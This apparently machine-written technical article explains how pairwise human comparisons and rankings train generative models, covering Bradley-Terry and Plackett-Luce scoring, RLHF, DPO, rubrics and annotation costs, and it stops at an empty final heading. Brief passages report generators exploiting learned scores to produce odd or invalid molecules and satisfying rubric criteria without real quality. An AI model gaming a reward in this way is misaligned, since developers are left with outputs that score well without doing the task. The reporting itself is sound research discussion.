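# Collecting pairwise human comparisons over lists of samples to train generative models

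## What a comparison over a list of samples is and how it trains a model

A generative model is a program that produces new images, texts or molecules after training on a large collection of existing ones. By default, it reproduces the whole range of its training data, including poor examples, so developers who want a particular kind of output have to steer it. One common way is to show people a few outputs at a time, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model until it produces more of what they chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used for language models.

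Suppose a model has generated four images from one prompt, and an annotator (a person who judges such outputs) drags them into order from best to worst. *GEMRec* (2023), a system for recommending image generators, has an interface like this, with four images to a batch. Each image is a sample, the four together are a list, and the finished order is a ranking. If the order is A, B, C, D, the annotator has put A above B, C and D, B above C and D, and C above D, which makes six pairwise comparisons. A list of n samples gives n(n−1)/2 comparisons, so a list of three gives three and a list of ten gives 45. To save its users effort, *Quality Metric Guided Portrait Line Drawing Generation from Unpaired Training Data* (2022) had them rank three drawings per question and counted each answer as three comparisons.

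A ranking records only how samples compare with each other, whereas a property label attaches a class, attribute or number to one sample alone, such as "smiling" or "7 out of 10". Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with smiles in *Generative Adversarial Ranking Nets*. People struggle to classify many faces as smiling or not smiling because the expression is somewhere in between, but they can still order a handful of faces by how strong the smile is. An evaluator is a program, trained predictor or laboratory test that can score any sample for a property, including samples that no person has looked at.

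Programs can also make the comparisons. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a language model picks the better image in each pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time. Other researchers derive "preferences" from labels they already have. The resulting files look the same as those containing human answers, so a reader has to check who or what made the comparisons.

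Ordering the samples within a list also differs from comparing one whole list with another. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives the example of two samples, one of a female software engineer and one of a male software engineer. Neither sample is better than the other, but a viewer may well prefer a set that contains both.

### From orders to scores

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the standard models treat each comparison as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assigns every sample an unobserved number, its latent score s, and sets

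P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB))).

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so under this model the odds of A beating B and of B beating C determine the odds of A beating C. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, which multiply to 3.5, so A must beat C 77.8% of the time. The model also assumes no interaction between two images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that this independence allows a network to score one image without reference to any other.

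The Plackett–Luce model is the usual extension to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a sequence of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of the four samples, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of picking a sample is its exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the samples still left. If images A to D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A is picked first with probability 64%, then B with probability 67%, then C over D with probability 73%. Multiplying these gives a 31% chance of the exact order A, B, C, D. An annotator sorting at random would produce that order one time in 24, or about 4%.

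When only two samples are left, the Plackett–Luce formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula. Plackett–Luce adds an assumption, Luce's axiom of choice. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) states that under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. The assumption is less plausible when a list contains near-copies, as lists of images generated from one prompt often do. For example, suppose a list has one landscape and one portrait, and a second, almost identical portrait is added. The two portraits will probably split the votes of people who like portraits, which will shift the odds between the first portrait and the landscape.

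### Three routes to a trained model

One way to use the comparisons is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a sample and returns a single score. The loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 when the network scores the winner one point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below. Developers then train the generator, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce samples with high predicted scores. The objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, for the KL divergence between the generator and its starting version, a measure of how far its outputs have drifted. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the generator near the kind of samples on which the reward model is accurate and stops the outputs from collapsing into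 a few high-scoring answers. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) note in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that teams usually alternate the two stages, gathering fresh comparisons in between. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that most teams cut the data down to pairs of one chosen and one rejected sample before training, whatever the annotators saw.

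Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the penalised objective has a known solution: the best generator π gives each sample its old probability under the starting version π_ref, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant for that prompt. Solving for the reward gives β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels, and the loss for a comparison becomes

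−log σ( β·log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β·log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1+exp(−t)). Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger when the generator currently has the pair in the wrong order. The team behind the image generator Qwen-Image used an adapted form of this loss. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators pick the best and the worst of several images made from the same prompt, and those two become the winner and the loser. DPO is simpler to run, but Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, the share of comparisons that the generator's samples win against a competitor's. Methods that maximise win rate, the reward-model route among them, do have that guarantee on paper. In their experiments those methods still fell short of expectations, because the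 optimisation itself is hard.

Yao and colleagues also build the ranking into the generator's own training. They use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a second network that normally classifies samples as real or fake, and they replace this classifier with a ranker. The ranker learns to reproduce the annotators' order on a list of real samples and to put a generated sample last, while the generator learns to produce samples that the ranker puts first. All the preferences concern samples from the existing dataset, so nobody has to judge generated samples during training. *Differential-Critic GAN* (2021) had done something similar with pairs only. In one test of the newer method, a program simulated the preferences by ordering handwritten digits by label, smaller digits first, in lists of seven to ten. The mean digit fell from 4.45 in the real data to 0.00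 in the generated images, meaning that the generator produced only zeros. For faces, people supplied about 500 comparisons of smiles, and a ranker fitted to those comparisons supplied many more. The mean smile score rose from 0.59 to 2.29, though that score also came from a trained ranker rather than from people.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to every latent score changes no probability in either model, so comparisons can identify the differences between scores but not their level. Four dreadful images can therefore produce the same data as four excellent ones. For samples that answer a prompt, Rafailov and colleagues show that one can add a different constant for each prompt without changing any predicted preference, so a score of 2 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another don't show which image is better. Even under a single prompt, the scores of two samples are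 comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. In a comparison graph, where the points are samples and the links are compared pairs, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that score differences leave a free constant in each connected part.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best generator under the penalised objective, so the missing reward level does not harm that kind of training. It does matter when deciding whether a sample is good enough to release. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes a simple remedy, which is to let annotators mark all the images for a prompt as unsatisfactory. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives a formal version, in which judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds determine both the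 level of the reward and its spread.

A ranking also doesn't specify how strongly the generator should favour the top of the list. Yao and colleagues have to set this by hand, through the spacing between the target scores they give to successive places. When each list contains all ten digits, the same rankings produce a target of about 15% zeros with a spacing of 0.1 and 99% with a spacing of 5. The generated proportions were close to these targets.

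Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, argue for ratings over comparisons because a rating records how good an image is, while a comparison records only which of two images is better. They trained one reward model on human choices between pairs of images and another on human ratings from 1 to 5, then used each to train an image generator. The ratings gave better-looking images, which they attribute to this difference. Their evidence is thin, because they show only example images side by side, with no count of how often people preferred them. The instructions also differed. Annotators comparing pairs had to put fidelity to the prompt first, while those giving ratings scored only visual quality and realism. The explanation is also incomplete at best. The reinforcement learning method they build on subtracts the average reward of each group of images made from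 the same prompt, so the absolute level of the rewards cancels out before it reaches the generator. If the ratings really helped, they probably did so by teaching the reward model more accurately how much better one image is than another.

### When there are no latent scores to find

Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if an annotator chooses as Bradley–Terry assumes, the best-fitting reward equals the logarithm of the annotator's implicit preference distribution, up to a constant. They also trained a small network on 32,768 simulated comparisons, and it closely recovered such a distribution.

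Real preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. Colour might decide one comparison and composition the next. No set of scores, one per sample, can reproduce a cycle, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes. Fitting still returns scores, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that they define the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

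Because of that weighting, the developers' choice of which pairs to show can determine the ranking and make the predictions badly wrong. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three samples equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If A–B and B–C each appear ten times as often as C–A, the best fit ranks A above B above C and predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, although people choose A over C only 30% of the time.

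A good fit is weak evidence that people have such scores in their heads. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds automatically when a dataset's winners are drawn from one source and its losers independently from another, such as a strong and a weak generator. The score then measures only how much more likely a sample is to come from the winners' source than from the losers' source. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if annotators partly fall back on default leanings instead of weighing the samples, any set of scores can explain the observed choices perfectly when combined with some pattern of defaults, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot rule out that explanation.

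Disagreement between annotators causes a related problem, which lists handle better than isolated pairs. Suppose half of the annotators rank three images A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone answered at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided annotators produce only two of the six possible orders, while random answers would produce all six. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports the general result that, with annotators of different types, pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more samples are necessary.

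## When to ask for comparisons instead of property labels or an evaluator

Developers usually choose comparisons over labels or an evaluator because people can order samples by a property that they cannot define. The drawback is that comparisons do not record how good a sample is.

Yao and colleagues argue that comparisons should be available when labels and evaluators are not, because comparing samples takes only partial knowledge of the property. A class label such as "smiling" requires a boundary between the classes, and a numerical label requires a scale that everyone applies in the same way to every sample. Labels and evaluators both require complete knowledge of the property, which users often lack. In drug design, for example, an expert may be unable to describe the structure of the drug she wants but still able to rank a few candidate structures.

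The smiling faces in the previous section illustrate the last step. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) traces the example to Parikh and Grauman, who in 2011 described one face that was clearly smiling, one that clearly wasn't, and one in between. Those faces are easy to compare, but two in-between faces may be as hard to compare as either is to label.

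The earlier steps are weaker than they look. People rate films out of ten without agreeing on what makes a film good, so ratings are possible without a definition, though noisy. Yao and colleagues also let the drug expert base her order on laboratory experiments, but an experiment that gives a number for each molecule is already an evaluator, and turning its numbers into an order loses information. Comparisons usually don't remove the need for an evaluator either, because a reward model is itself an evaluator fitted to comparisons. The practical question is often which kind of data to build the evaluator from.

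### Can people order what they cannot define?

The closest test of the drug-design example is *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023), in which 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis saw pairs of molecules and chose which one they would follow up in an early search for drug candidates. The question was deliberately vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and from gut feeling. They gave more than 5,000 answers over several months.

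In two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, everyone in a round compared the same 200 pairs. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. With the two options chosen about equally often, this means two chemists gave the same answer on roughly 70% and 66% of pairs. Chemists agreed better with their own earlier answers on 20 repeated pairs, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.59. After the first round, some complained of "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained parts known to be toxic. Choung and colleagues filtered such molecules out, but agreement did not rise.

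A network trained on the answers could predict choices on new pairs. Its accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.6 after 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 after 5,000 and was still rising. The network's scores correlated at no more than about 0.4 with standard computed properties, including the usual formula for drug-likeness. Chemists may be responding to something that existing evaluators miss, although noise in the answers would also weaken the correlations. The study supports the claim that experts can compare molecules on a property nobody has defined, with moderate agreement. It does not show that the preferred molecules make better drugs, or that the same chemists would have done worse giving ratings instead.

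Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the two formats against each other in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using crowd workers. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and randomly assigned every worker either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair. They converted the numbers into orderings and counted the errors in both groups. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, have no right answers, so their figures are rates of disagreement between workers.

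| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |

Comparing did better than scoring on every task. If people compared two items by first scoring each one privately, the two methods would have done about equally well, so Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is a different mental process. The advantage was smallest for taglines, though, which is the task most like judging creative work.

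A comparison also carries less information than a number, so fewer errors per answer do not guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers at a time and measured the squared error of the resulting estimates on a common scale. Comparisons gave much lower error than numbers on city distances (0.168 against 0.330), modestly lower error on piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and slightly higher error on spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). The researchers advise trying both formats on a few samples with known answers before choosing.

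Narimanzadeh and colleagues used a simulation to test comparisons against majority voting, a common way of producing labels in which several people each answer yes or no. They simulated 512 items, such as online comments, each with a true level of toxicity, and 100 raters who perceived that level with some error and had personal thresholds for calling a comment toxic. In one arm, three raters voted on each item, making 1,536 votes. In the other, raters saw random pairs and picked the more toxic comment or declared a tie. The Elo system, known from chess, turned these results into ratings, and every comment with an above-average rating was labeled "toxic". They measured success by the F1 score, averaged over 25 runs, which is high only if a method finds most of the toxic comments and raises few false alarms.

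Comparisons and voting did equally well with as many comparisons as votes when the difficulty came from raters perceiving the items differently or from spammers answering at random. Comparisons did better when there were more of them than votes. They also did better as the raters' thresholds became more varied, and when thresholds varied widely, they beat voting at the same number of tasks, even with more than three votes per item. When the simulated raters shared a prejudice about an irrelevant feature, such as the profile photo, comparisons reproduced it but to a smaller degree.

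The simulation favours comparisons in two ways. First, it assumes that personal thresholds affect votes but not comparisons, so the result partly follows from that assumption. Second, about half of the simulated comments were toxic, which suits a method that labels everything above average as toxic. If only one comment in twenty were toxic, that method would wrongly label many comments as toxic. Real people judged 820 pairs of Twitter conversations twice each, but the study collected no majority votes from them. Their answers only helped to establish how accuracy grows with the number of comparisons.

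### The rare-digit experiment

Yao and colleagues claim that preferences also have an advantage when the wanted kind of sample is rare. They kept only 0.5% of the sixes in a set of handwritten digits, leaving about 25 sixes and some 45,000 images of other digits, and trained their ranking network on preferences that put a six above any other digit. The network learned to generate sixes, while Elastic-InfoGAN, a generator designed for unbalanced data, did not. Adding the generated sixes to a digit classifier's training data raised the share of sixes it recognised by 8.9 percentage points.

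A program built the preferences in this experiment from the class labels, so nobody compared any images. Pairing 25 sixes with 45,000 other digits gives more than a million preferences, but they add no information to the labels. Yao and colleagues say that Elastic-InfoGAN failed because it relies on class labels and had too few sixes. However, Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe *Elastic-InfoGAN* as unsupervised and train it on unlabelled images. The experiment therefore compared a method trained with information about which images were sixes with one trained without it.

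A fairer baseline would be a generator that is given the labels and trained on the sixes more often. Ojha and colleagues mention such resampling as a known remedy when class labels are available. The experiment is still useful evidence that training on rankings can make a generator concentrate on a rare class, but it is not a reason to collect comparisons from people, since anyone who can label the sixes already has the data.

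### Checkers and rubrics

A checker takes effort to build, but it can then score any number of samples, including ones from late in training that may no longer resemble anything people have compared. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In programming, it can run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this approach depends on having a verifiable right answer.

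An evaluator learned from comparisons is less reliable on samples unlike its training data. When Choung and colleagues used their network's scores to steer a molecule generator, they had to stop the optimisation near the limit of the scores in their data. Beyond that limit, the generator exploited the scores and produced odd or invalid molecules. Yao and colleagues fairly object that evaluating every generated sample can be expensive, which is a serious problem for laboratory tests but a minor one for most unit tests.

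Where no checker exists, developers increasingly use rubrics, or written lists of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical scheme: each prompt has its own criteria, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. Suppose a customer asks about a refund, and the rubric gives a weight of 3 to stating the deadline, 1 to giving a contact address and −2 to inventing a policy. A response earns points equal to the size of the weight for each good criterion it meets and each bad one it avoids, and its score is those points divided by the 6 available. A response that states the deadline, omits the address and invents nothing scores (3 + 2)/6, or 0.83. If it also invents a policy, it scores 3/6, or 0.5.

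Rubrics became a common training signal in 2025 and 2026. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) bases its rubrics on guidance from subject experts for domains without a checker, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also addresses. Rubrics can help even where a checker exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics that checking the final answer would miss.

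People can sometimes describe part of a property that they can't fully define, which weakens the accessibility argument. Someone who can't define a good letter of apology can probably list six things it should contain. But the list will cover only what its writer thought of, and a generator can learn to satisfy the criteria without writing a good letter. Comparisons can help find the missing criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* cites recent methods that derive rubrics from pairwise comparisons, so people can choose between samples before working out their reasons.

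### The case for recording strength

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2019) proves that keeping only the order of each person's ratings discards useful information, even if all we know about how each person uses the scale is that better items get higher scores. People commonly keep only the order because they distrust ratings, since one person's 7 may be another's 4.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so there is no ranking to use, and a method that relies only on rankings can do no better than a random guess, which is right 50% of the time. Always picking the item with the higher score is not reliably better. If one reviewer always gives higher scores than the other, which item scores higher depends only on who reviewed it. Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-scoring item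 with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores, such as (1 + w)/2 with w = gap/(1 + gap).

In their example, the items have true values of 4 and 7. The first reviewer would score them 1 and 5, and the second would score them 6 and 8. If the first reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 1 and 8, and the rule picks the better item with probability 94%. If the assignment is reversed, the worse item gets 6 and the better one gets 5, but the gap is only 1, so the rule still picks the better item 25% of the time. The average over the two assignments is 59%. The rule beats guessing for any pair of scales, because whenever one assignment gives the worse item a higher score, the other favours the better item by a larger gap.

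The guaranteed gain can be tiny. If the first reviewer reported the true values and the second added 100 to each, the success rate would be 50.01%. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd tasks, where people's scores may not match the order they would give. Their result supports keeping ratings that careful reviewers have already given, but it is a weak reason to replace comparisons if a project can show both samples to the same person.

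Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a stronger case for recording the strength of each preference, based on trade-offs between prompts. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better wording on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but most developers would rather have A. Their proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. The developers' comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that sees only those comparisons must give both developers the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less.

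Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently people choose a response, not how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and safe medical advice to unsafe advice, so the two improvements can produce the same score gap. People could reveal how they trade off these improvements by comparing whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one such judgement might take a labeller weeks.

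Five labellers gave more than 25,000 estimates of how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. In one experiment, labellers priced the differences between two models' responses to three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO, which uses only the ranking. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The test somewhat favours the payment method, because labellers who have just priced three differences may add up those prices when they choose a model.

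The gains were less clear for a full language model trained on the real data. The payment method picked the preferred response on 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO on 51.1%, both barely above chance. Weighting the pairs by the amounts widened the gap, with the payment method at 56.7% and DPO at 52.8%, as one would expect from a method that concentrates on important cases. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style, with 66.7% against 55.6%.

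*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry model can learn a significant amount about the strength of preferences from order alone. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), identical comparisons can come from populations with very different strengths of preference, but a model trained on them may still come close to the best outcome. An easy compromise is to let annotators say whether a sample is slightly or much better. The method in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits such graded answers directly and predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

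Developers can also collect both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, which puts both on one scale. In simulations with a fixed budget, combining the two formats beat using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. This is because ratings quickly identify the poor samples but tend to bunch at the top of the scale, where comparisons can still separate the good samples.

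### A procedure, applied to three tasks

Taken together, these results suggest the following order of decisions.

1. If a test measures the wanted property and is cheap enough to run on every generated sample, use it, and ask people only about what it misses.
2. If someone can write criteria that two readers would apply in the same way, use a rubric, and check its verdicts against a small set of human comparisons.
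3. For whatever remains, have people compare some samples and rate others in a small trial, and keep the format with fewer errors or better agreement.
4. If training has to trade gains on some prompts against losses on others, or if samples must reach a minimum standard, record strength or a rating as well as the order.

Code with tests rarely needs human comparisons, because unit tests can check every program the model writes, which is more than any annotator could review. Tests don't measure readability, but programmers already write down rules for it, such as using descriptive names and avoiding duplicated functions, so a rubric is the natural supplement. Comparisons are useful mainly for checking that the rubric rewards code that programmers prefer.

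There is no test for the style of an illustration, and a rubric covers only what a client can put into words, such as "no text" or "three birds". The right mood is the kind of property that the accessibility argument describes, so comparisons are a sensible default. The narrow result for taglines is still a reason to run the trial. Having annotators quickly rate every image and then compare the best ones would probably use their effort well, and the ratings would also show when none of the images is good enough.

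Molecule design needs all of these methods. Software can compute simple properties such as weight and reject known toxic structures, as Novartis did before showing molecules to its chemists. Laboratory tests measure whether a molecule works, but they are too expensive to run on every generated candidate. Chemists' comparisons can help decide which candidates to test. The question should be narrower than the one at Novartis, since Choung and colleagues say real projects would need to give chemists more detail, such as existing data on activity. Chemists agreed on only about two pairs in three, so a score learned from their comparisons is better suited to ordering a shortlist than to driving a generator without limits.

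## What comparisons cost in time and money

People usually answer a comparison faster than they give a rating, but the measured reduction in time ranges from more than half to almost nothing. Researchers choosing between the two therefore have to consider both how long each answer takes and how much it reveals about the samples.

### How long an answer takes

The largest saving comes from a small test on paintings. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, asked seven people to rate ten paintings from 1 to 10 for beauty and for liking, and to choose the better painting in ten pairs. They excluded participants who gave constant answers, which left five people. A comparison took 10.71 seconds on average and a rating 27.28 seconds, a saving of about 60%. In each format, the reported times for beauty and liking are identical, so each figure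 probably covers two answers. The saving was 45% for abstract paintings and 74% for representational ones, but with five people and five pairs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found that comparisons saved almost no time over ratings for image captions. Eight people answered ten questions in each of three formats. They averaged 10.16 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted its image, 9.45 seconds to choose the better match from two images with captions, and 9.52 seconds to choose the better of two captions for the same image. Most of the gap is due to one slow participant, without whom the averages are 9.0, 8.9 and 9.1 seconds.

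Minni and colleagues explain that a comparison roughly doubles the reading, which offsets the quicker decision. By this reasoning, comparing is faster only when it saves more time on the decision than the second sample takes to read. Comparing saves a lot of time with paintings, because people can take one in at a glance but may hesitate between a 6 and a 7. Captions take longer to read relative to the decision. But reading a caption once cannot account for most of the time spent rating it. If people read both captions in full when comparing, each took at most 4.7 seconds, which leaves over five seconds of each rating for something else. Participants said they often reread a caption to decide where it belonged on the scale.

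Comparing long texts takes far more time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports times for four annotators who compared long answers to difficult questions about a document. Choosing between two answers took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. When annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, the average was 455 seconds, only 9% longer, so extra questions add little time once someone has read both answers. Both averages leave out unusually long times, to reduce the effect of breaks. Nobody rated single answers, so the study doesn't show whether comparing saves time on long texts.

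The extra 36 seconds produced about ten training pairs for every pair of answers, compared with one from a plain choice. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and CH-Wang and colleagues treated each new version as preferred to the one before. People had not compared these versions, so the preferences were assumed. Even so, when people compared the trained models' answers, the model trained on the rewriting steps had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for the one trained on plain choices. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so its size is very uncertain. A model trained on only the first and last version of each answer, with the same number of pairs as the plain choices, reached 1612, so the larger number of pairs was not the main reason for the gain.

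Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *E3mo-Bench*, describe a larger project, which scored the emotions in video clips for pleasantness, intensity and dominance. They estimate that its 35,639 pairwise comparisons by people cost about 60% as much as conventional ratings would have. Much of the saving probably came from needing fewer answers. Fifteen people had rated each clip in a smaller reference set, and rating the remaining 2,141 clips the same way, on all three qualities, would have taken about 96,000 ratings. But the comparisons relied on that reference set to fix the scale, and on language models for starting estimates of the scores. A project without either would need more comparisons.

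### Times and errors on Mechanical Turk

The crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues, described in the previous section, also recorded how long people took. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the study, revises several of the 2014 figures. In the revised results, workers disagreed slightly more when comparing taglines than when scoring them, so comparing no longer beats scoring on every task.

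| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers | Median time comparing | Median time giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
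| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

These times are for whole tasks. Workers who made comparisons finished in 44% to 73% of the time the others needed, but they may have given fewer answers, because their version presented the same items in pairs. If each photograph appeared in only one pair, ten photographs required ten age estimates but only five comparisons. A comparison would then have taken 6.2 seconds, against 7.0 seconds for an estimate, a much smaller saving. On the same assumption, a single comparison took longer than a single number on five of the seven tasks. The experiments therefore show that people get through a set of items faster by comparing them, but not that each comparison is faster than a rating.

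Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers on three tasks, and giving numbers led to a lower squared error than making comparisons only on the spelling mistakes task. Even that result is close to a tie, because the gap was 0.008 and the uncertainty on each figure is about 0.04. Comparisons also put the paragraphs in a better order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.277 against 0.129 for numbers, where 0 means an unrelated order and 1 a perfect one.

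A low error rate per answer can mislead, as the city distance results show. Workers' own numbers put the distances in the wrong order only slightly more often than direct comparisons did (20% against 17%). But after combining five workers' answers, tau was 0.085 for numbers and 0.547 for comparisons. This is probably because workers' guesses differed greatly in scale, so one person's very large numbers could dominate the average. The error rate doesn't reflect this problem because it only measures the order within each worker's answers.

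### Where comparisons and ratings break even

If a project collects n ratings of d samples, each sample receives n/d ratings, and the squared error of its average is σ_R²·d/n, where σ_R is the typical error of one rating. Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error from n comparisons also shrinks in proportion to d/n, provided n is large enough and the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. Because both errors shrink at the same rate, a format that is more accurate at 10,000 answers will still be more accurate at 100,000. The choice therefore depends on how noisy each answer is and how many answers people can give per hour.

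The theorem does not determine exactly where the two formats break even. In one ordinary case, where the noise in a comparison equals the largest score a sample can have, the 2014 bounds only place the constant in front of σ²·d/n between about 0.00002 and 10,000.

A more useful estimate is possible for samples of similar quality. Suppose an annotator senses the difference between two samples with a typical error of σ_C and reports only which one seems better. Under a model with normally distributed errors, the answer carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of the difference. However, each comparison also tells us about two samples at once. Putting these together gives a squared error of about (π/4)·σ_C²·d/n, so for the same number of paid hours, comparisons win when

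0.79 × σ_C² × seconds per comparison < σ_R² × seconds per rating.

Here is what the measured times buy in ten paid hours:

| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons win if σ_C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 3,361 | 1,320 | 1.80 × σ_R |
| Captions, different images | 3,810 | 3,543 | 1.17 × σ_R |

For long answers, ten hours buy only 86 plain comparisons, or 79 with marked passages.

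If people compared two samples by rating each one in their heads, the two errors would combine to make σ_C equal to 1.41 × σ_R. Comparisons would still be better than ratings for paintings, because people can answer so many more of them. For captions, ratings would be better unless people judge a difference more accurately than they can by rating each caption separately. Most of the Mechanical Turk error rates suggest that they do, but the advantage varies a lot between tasks.

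A pilot can show whether comparisons are a better use of money than ratings. Suppose ratings of the same sample have a standard deviation of 2 points, and two samples truly differ by 2 points. Comparisons are then the better choice if people pick the worse painting less than 29% of the time, or the worse caption less than 20% of the time. This assumes that rating errors are random. If different people rate different samples, differences in how they use the scale add further errors, which favors comparisons. But comparing samples of very different quality wastes money, because the answer is predictable.

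The existing studies give only rough estimates of the noise. Bethi and colleagues report that people's answers correlated about 30% less when they compared paintings than when they rated them, which counts against comparing. But they left out pairs that a person had rated equally, which were probably among the hardest to order. Minni and colleagues found the opposite for captions. Two people agreed on 95% of comparisons between different images and 90% of those between captions for the same image, but on only 85% of the orders implied by their ratings. The comparisons between different images were easy, since the two items differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale.

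Bethi and colleagues also estimate the time needed to label 1,000 paintings. Five ratings per painting would take about 38 hours, five comparisons about 15 hours, and ten comparisons about 30 hours. Their network learned better with more comparisons, and the improvement levelled off only at seven to ten per painting. For representational paintings, its accuracy with ten comparisons was within 5–10% of that of a network trained on ratings, and the gap was larger for abstract paintings. The 30-hour figure is therefore the fairer one to use, which gives a saving of 21% over ratings. The real saving may be smaller, because a program derived the training comparisons from existing ratings, so they did not include any extra noise that people might add when they compare paintings directly.

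### From hours to money

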